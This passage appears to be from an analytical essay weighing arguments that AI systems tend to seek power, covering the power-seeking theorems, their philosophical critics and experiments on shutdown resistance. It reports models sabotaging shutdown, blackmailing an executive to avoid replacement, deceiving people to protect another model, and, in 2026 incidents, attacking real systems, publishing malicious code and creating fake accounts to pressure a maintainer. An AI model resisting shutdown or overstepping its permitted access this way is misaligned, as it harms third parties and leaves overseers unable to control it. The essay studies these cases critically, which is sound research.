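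But a machine can only balance the goals it has. If the dam controller's only goal is the water level, drowning the town doesn't conflict with any of its goals. Its intelligence may let it understand exactly what its operators meant, but caring about what they meant is a goal. Pinker himself holds that goals come from outside intelligence, so he can't also count on intelligence to supply a concern for the town.

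His point about the designers is better. Engineers do test their machines, and industrial societies have greatly reduced deaths from accidents, by more than 95% in several areas according to Pinker. Testing would catch a dam controller that floods towns whenever it can, but it might miss one that behaves safely only during tests.

### How general is the tendency?

Russell's robot is one example, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a general result about goals in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cite LeCun, Zador, Pinker and Mitchell for the suspicion that the worry about power-seeking is anthropomorphic, and they attribute the tendency to seek power to symmetries in an agent's environment.

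In Turner and colleagues' simplest example, an agent at a junction can shut down for good, go left into a room with one place where it can stay, or go right into a room with two. The reward for each place is unspecified, but if the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a single place is worth 1/2 on average and the better of two is worth 2/3. They define power in roughly this way, as an agent's average ability to achieve its goal across many possible goals.

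They then take any assignment of rewards and shuffle the rewards among the places. Whenever an assignment makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of matching places makes right better, so right is at least as good in at least half of the shuffles. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a stronger result for shutdown. The agent can remain forever in any of four places, and only one of them is being off, so avoiding shutdown is best in at least three-quarters of the shuffles. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best to die at once.

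The theorem covers agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Their claim that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others is a conjecture. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since argued that trained systems don't optimise their reward, which would limit how far the theorem applies to them. It also cites 2023 work by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that extends the analysis to goals an agent learns in training.

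Turner thought both sides of the 2019 debate were confused. The fact that evolution gave animals a survival instinct doesn't imply that machines that didn't evolve will lack one. But he also thought LeCun and Zador had asked a good question when they asked why an objective chosen by people should reward the pursuit of power. He thought both sides should have been discussing how *probable* it is that seeking power is the best policy, given the machine's surroundings and what we know about its objective. Russell had described one case in which seeking power is the best policy, and his opponents had described ways to avoid that case.

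In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) objects that we learn little about any actual agent by counting shuffled goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Shuffling his preferences produces the opposite one, along with many that favour blackmail or murder, but their number doesn't make him any more likely to have had them. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going in. Anyone who replies that a sensible agent would treat those states as much the same is no longer arguing from the number of states.

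This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the theorem to predict what a trained machine will do, because engineers don't shuffle rewards at random. It doesn't affect the coffee robot, which has a goal somebody might really choose. The question for that robot is how far it would go. Thorstad points out that money is useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that a machine would want power enough to disempower humanity for it, as well as that power would be useful to it.

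### Useful to have, or worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that something would be useful to have to the claim that agents will pursue it. Whether they will pursue it also depends on the drawbacks and risks. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, if an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk.

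Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, gives it desires chosen at random, and asks which choices those desires would tend to favour. He finds that Sia would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more options later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or greater intelligence, and concludes that the tendencies he does find support Bostrom's fears only weakly.

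His result depends on what "random" means. In his model, knowing how much Sia likes one possible world gives us no information about how much it likes another. Real goals are more orderly. An agent that values a world with a million paperclips will value a world with a million and one about as much, and such an agent will find extra wire useful in many situations. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow asks critics which distribution of desires they would use instead. This is a fair request, because people who say that "most" goals lead to power-seeking are also relying on some distribution.

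*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Bostrom had similarly noted that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks efficient technology or has rivals as strong as itself. The thesis is therefore a poor guide to how weak machines would behave.

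Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute a separate claim, that an agent would want to keep its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby neglect the means to any goal it has. Suppose the chess robot lets an engineer switch it to checkers. When it stops playing chess, it no longer wants to play chess, so it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants.

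One can reply that the robot decides whether to let the engineer in before the change, while it still has a goal that concerns future games of chess. Letting the engineer in would set back that goal, as a bad move would. Gallow's finding that even an agent with random desires is biased towards preserving them supports this reply. LeCun's plan for correctable objectives needs the robot to cooperate before the change, and Southan, Ward and Semler give it no reason to do so, though they may be right that a robot whose goals have already changed has made no mistake.

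### Is this the illustrator's mistake again?

Yudkowsky's illustrator reached a human conclusion by reasoning that looked neutral but relied on a human taste. One way to check Omohundro's and Russell's arguments for the same mistake is to change the machine and see whether the conclusion changes. The illustrator's alien would want the woman whatever goals it started with. The coffee robot, however, leaves the button alone if the penalty is above 0.1, if nobody is going to switch it off, or if its goal is to be off. A conclusion that changes with the machine's goal and situation doesn't come from human nature.

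Human assumptions can still enter the argument at other points. Some people argue that a superintelligence will be able to acquire resources at little cost and will therefore acquire them. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so people who argue this way have already assumed something about what the machine wants. Zador suspected that people think of killing as the robot's solution because humans so often choose it.

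The largest assumption is that the machine has a goal about the outside world. LeCun said in 2019 that AI systems learned a task in advance and then carried it out without regard to the objective. A machine like that has no reason to protect itself, however useful survival would be to a machine with goals. To show that they aren't projecting human motives onto machines, Omohundro and Russell need evidence that real machines change their actions to reach the same result when someone gets in the way, as the adding machine seemed to do when it kept arriving at 67. Calculations can't supply that evidence, because each starts with a goal that Omohundro, Russell or Turner wrote in.

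## Whether present AI systems have goals, and whether these are human-like

Pinker accuses people of imagining machines with the wrong goals. Other critics think present AI systems have no goals at all, so anyone who says that a language model wants something, even to deliver a cup of coffee, is already projecting human traits onto it. If these critics are right, Omohundro's and Russell's arguments could be valid and still not apply to the machines we have.

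The 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* makes this case by comparing two famous stories with the transcripts behind them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a visual puzzle that keeps robots off websites, hired a person online to solve it and lied to them by claiming to have bad eyesight. In fact, the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and had given it an account, a credit card and the false name Mary Brown. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told a London audience in 2025 that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server because it "really doesn't want to be shut down". The researchers in that experiment had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. They then showed it an email saying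 that the company was shutting it down because renewable energy was no longer the aim, and explaining how it might copy itself.

Hinton defended his reading with the instrumental argument for self-preservation. Mitchell replied that people don't behave this way, since someone you send for coffee doesn't start accumulating all the resources in the world. She thinks fluent language misleads us. Nobody imagines that Sora, an AI system that makes videos, worries about being switched off before it finishes a video.

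The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo supplies the essay's philosophical argument. A living cell has to take in matter from its surroundings while keeping itself separate from them, and it falls apart if it gets this wrong, so things can be good or bad for the cell. Di Paolo thinks an AI would care about surviving only if it had a body in this sense, made of parts that depend on each other and could fail. He imagines a robot that loses any skill it doesn't practise but overheats when it practises. Ask it to do something, and it might suggest tomorrow instead. A chatbot has no such stake in what it does, because a wrong word doesn't damage it. (Training is a partial exception, since a model's outputs there affect what it becomes.)

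In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, Boudry uses his earlier argument about blind selection to reach a similar conclusion about self-preservation. Milton Mueller, in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), calls general machine intelligence itself an "illusion that distorts and distracts" digital governance.

### What counts as a goal

One can accept most of this and still say that a machine has a goal. Bostrom gives the example of a driver who says that her car didn't want to start this morning. She is projecting. If a mechanic replaces the flat battery, the car starts rather than failing in some other way. Yudkowsky's adding machine, by contrast, kept arriving at 67. A goal in this sense is a pattern in behaviour, and a system can show it without feeling anything. Bostrom allows for a highly intelligent system with nothing resembling human beliefs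 and desires, and suggests the more neutral term "optimization process" for it.

Di Paolo's argument is about whether survival could matter to a machine for its own sake. He may well be right that it couldn't matter to a chatbot, but Russell's coffee robot doesn't have to value survival for its own sake to disable the person who might switch it off. The main weakness of Hinton's story about the renewable-energy chatbot is that the researchers supplied the means as well as the goal, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbot worked out for itself. That people supplied the goal matters less, because Russell's robot also gets its goal from people.

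Mitchell's comparison with Sora overlooks a difference other than language. A video generator makes a video and stops, whereas an AI agent can work for hours, detect that something has failed and try another approach. One could find the pattern in such an agent.

Suppose such an agent interferes when someone tries to switch it off. There are at least four possible explanations, and they predict different things:

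- If it has a drive to survive or dominate, it should resist whether or not it has a task to finish, and more strongly when the threat is permanent.
- If it is reasoning instrumentally, it should resist when a shutdown would get in the way of its task, and comply when the task is done or when obeying is part of the goal.
- If its instructions confused it, clearer ones should fix the problem.
- If it is imitating people or fictional machines, its conduct should depend on what kind of story it seems to be in, and it may protect itself when this serves no task.

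### Interfering with a shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave several models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did this often, sometimes even when Palisade had told it beforehand to comply if a shutdown came. Landymore reports in *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a “Survival Drive”* that Palisade had no robust explanation for this behaviour.

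Researchers at Google DeepMind then built a similar test and varied the instructions. They counted a model as complying only if it went straight on to the request that would shut it down. Saving its answers first or looking around the computer counted as non-compliance, so the non-compliance figures include much that nobody would call sabotage. They ran each version 1,000 times with the company's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

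| Instructions and situation | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the problems are finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. A strong survival drive should have shown up when a model faced being wiped, and it didn't. A weak one could still be there, hidden by a stronger tendency to follow instructions.

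The DeepMind researchers concluded that the original instructions were ambiguous because they required the model both to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down. Gemini's written reasoning supports this conclusion. In a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning, Gemini wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. It did so in 89% of the non-compliant runs with a warning, though there were far fewer of these. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but did not end it. The DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's wording and found it less effective than their own.

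But we would expect nearly the same results if the models were reasoning instrumentally. Telling a model that shutdown takes priority has the same effect as the penalty in Russell's example, and a model that has already finished the problems loses nothing by being shut down. A contributor to the Palisade study has since agreed with the DeepMind side that the resistance to shutdown comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, not from a general wish to survive.

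People still disagree about how reassuring it is that a one-sentence instruction can fix the problem. If engineers can set a model's priorities in plain English and the model reliably follows them, LeCun's safeguards look quite practical. A pessimist will answer that the instruction covers only shutdown, just as Russell's penalty covered only the button.

### Lessons from the apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) think that much research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, repeats a famous scientific mistake. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and say they want better research because the risks may be real.

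In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and that Nim's longest sentence was 16 signs begging for an orange. Nobody had asked how often an ape signing more or less at random would produce something impressive.

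Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on striking anecdotes, lack of control conditions, and readiness to use words such as "pretend" and "willing" in AI research. One study reported that the models o3 and DeepSeek R1 often cheat at chess. They accept this for o3 because it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones.

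One suggested check on shutdown experiments is to keep the conflict between instructions but change the scenario. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, will waver between the two, and nobody would find that alarming. This is a good way to find out whether shutdown has any special significance for a model. It is less reassuring about safety, because if a model obeys shutdown orders only most of the time, its operators have an unreliable off switch, even if the cause is conflicting instructions.

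Their comparison with acting is more fundamental. A good actor can play a gangster who shoots his rivals without revealing anything about what the actor wants or how he behaves at home. A language model can also take on many roles, so playing a villain in an invented scenario is poor evidence that it has a villain's goals. However, the comparison assumes that the model acts like a villain only in invented scenarios.

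### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and AISI both found that models had attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Nobody had designed these tests to tempt a model into misbehaving, so they avoid one of the main objections to the earlier experiments.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, although a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for other cases and found none as severe. Such conduct is therefore rare, though most of those transcripts will have involved no comparable opportunity.

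In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package in a public repository. Registering there required an email address, which required a phone number, which required money, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email service that the repository hadn't blocked. It published the package, and 15 systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one of these systems to get into a real security company's database.

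This evidence was missing from Omohundro's and Russell's calculations. When one way of reaching a result was blocked, the model found another, as the adding machine did. It also tried to get money, for much the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot would.

The behaviour in these four cases looks very little like a dominance drive. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of them, and no attempt to hide anything. One model stopped its attack when it realised its surroundings were real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, which would be odd for a machine seeking power, and broke into outside systems after that attempt failed.

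Unclear instructions explain some of the conduct, since the prompts didn't say which systems the models were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead far less often.

They explain Mythos 5's behaviour much less well. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, and when Anthropic edited the transcript to make this less plausible, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on as before. It stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that the system was real. Anthropic also took the responses Mythos 5 had received from the network and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model that had no attack under way. These copies were much more likely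 than the original to recognise that the system was real.

If a person did this, we would call it rationalising. Anthropic has grounds for saying the same of the model, because the same model interpreted the same evidence differently when its task depended on the answer. Saying so only because the transcript sounds like somebody making excuses would be anthropomorphic. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, it said it shouldn't have relied on Claude's own statements about its beliefs. Reading the transcript as sincere human testimony had made the model look better than it was.

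AISI's incident came to light on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* says it had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled some safety filters. Its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, counts 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, in 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

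iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real". The model still treated the developers as characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often attacked even where, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. If a model knows that an attack would harm real people, playing a role doesn't excuse it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such conduct as evidence of a fault even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

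UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports similar attacks by an OpenAI model, which used fake identities and attacked more often than its predecessors. In a replica of the incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the company's newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether such gains come from better training or from newer models being better at noticing tests.

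In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while the models worked as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case of sabotage. This is evidence against the view that such models want to escape human control, because a model that wanted to would have had a good reason to sabotage the research.

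### Motives learned from people

Bostrom listed three ways to predict a superintelligent machine's goals. Its designers might have given it a known goal, or it might pursue subgoals that help achieve most goals. He called the third "predictability through inheritance". If engineers made a digital mind by copying a person's brain in detail, it might keep that person's motives, though Bostrom warned that the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them.

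Language models learn from what people write, including memoirs, crime novels and decades of stories about computers that resist being shut down. Summerfield and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that models can copy and generalise the schemes people use to deceive others and gain power, since these are in the training data, and that later safety training may only partly suppress them. If so, someone who expects a language model to show a human motive isn't necessarily projecting, because the training data gives independent grounds for expecting it.

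Two results from a 2025 experiment by Anthropic fit imitation better than instrumental reasoning. In the experiment, a model working for a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Most of the models tested resorted to blackmail even when they were given no explicit goal and were told that the replacement would have the same priorities. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning about what the company needed. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the scenario left few other options and put the model under heavy pressure. The scenario also resembles the plot of a thriller, and imitation should be strongest when a situation closely resembles familiar fiction.

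The other result comes from researchers at two Californian universities. Fortune (2026) reports that they gave seven models a task that would lead to another model being shut down, and that all seven tried to protect it, sometimes by deceiving people or disabling the shutdown. Saving another model doesn't obviously help with the task, and a selfish machine would have little reason to do it. But loyalty to one's own kind is common in human writing, and the models may have learned it there. Repeating the experiment with an ordinary spreadsheet program in place of the other model would help test this. If the models protected the program too, loyalty would be the wrong explanation.

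The idea that AI systems inherit traits from human writing also gives optimists some support, because people write about honesty, restraint and respect for other people's property. Opus 4.7's response to signs that its attack was unauthorised somewhat supports Mitchell's view that intelligent machines would acquire social values, but Mythos 5 apparently had the relevant knowledge and attacked anyway.

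Imitation and instrumental reasoning can also work together, since a model could learn from people how to pursue a goal as well as which goals to have. They are easiest to distinguish in dull work, because an imitated survival instinct should appear mainly in scenes that resemble stories about survival, whereas instrumental reasoning should appear wherever something blocks a task. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, nobody was threatening the models, and they kept at a technical exercise for between 10 and 34 hours. This favours instrumental reasoning, although the models may have been imitating hackers, since the exercise cast them in that role. Mitchell, who doubts that these systems want anything, told Quanta Magazine that if they have access to your bank account, the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing".
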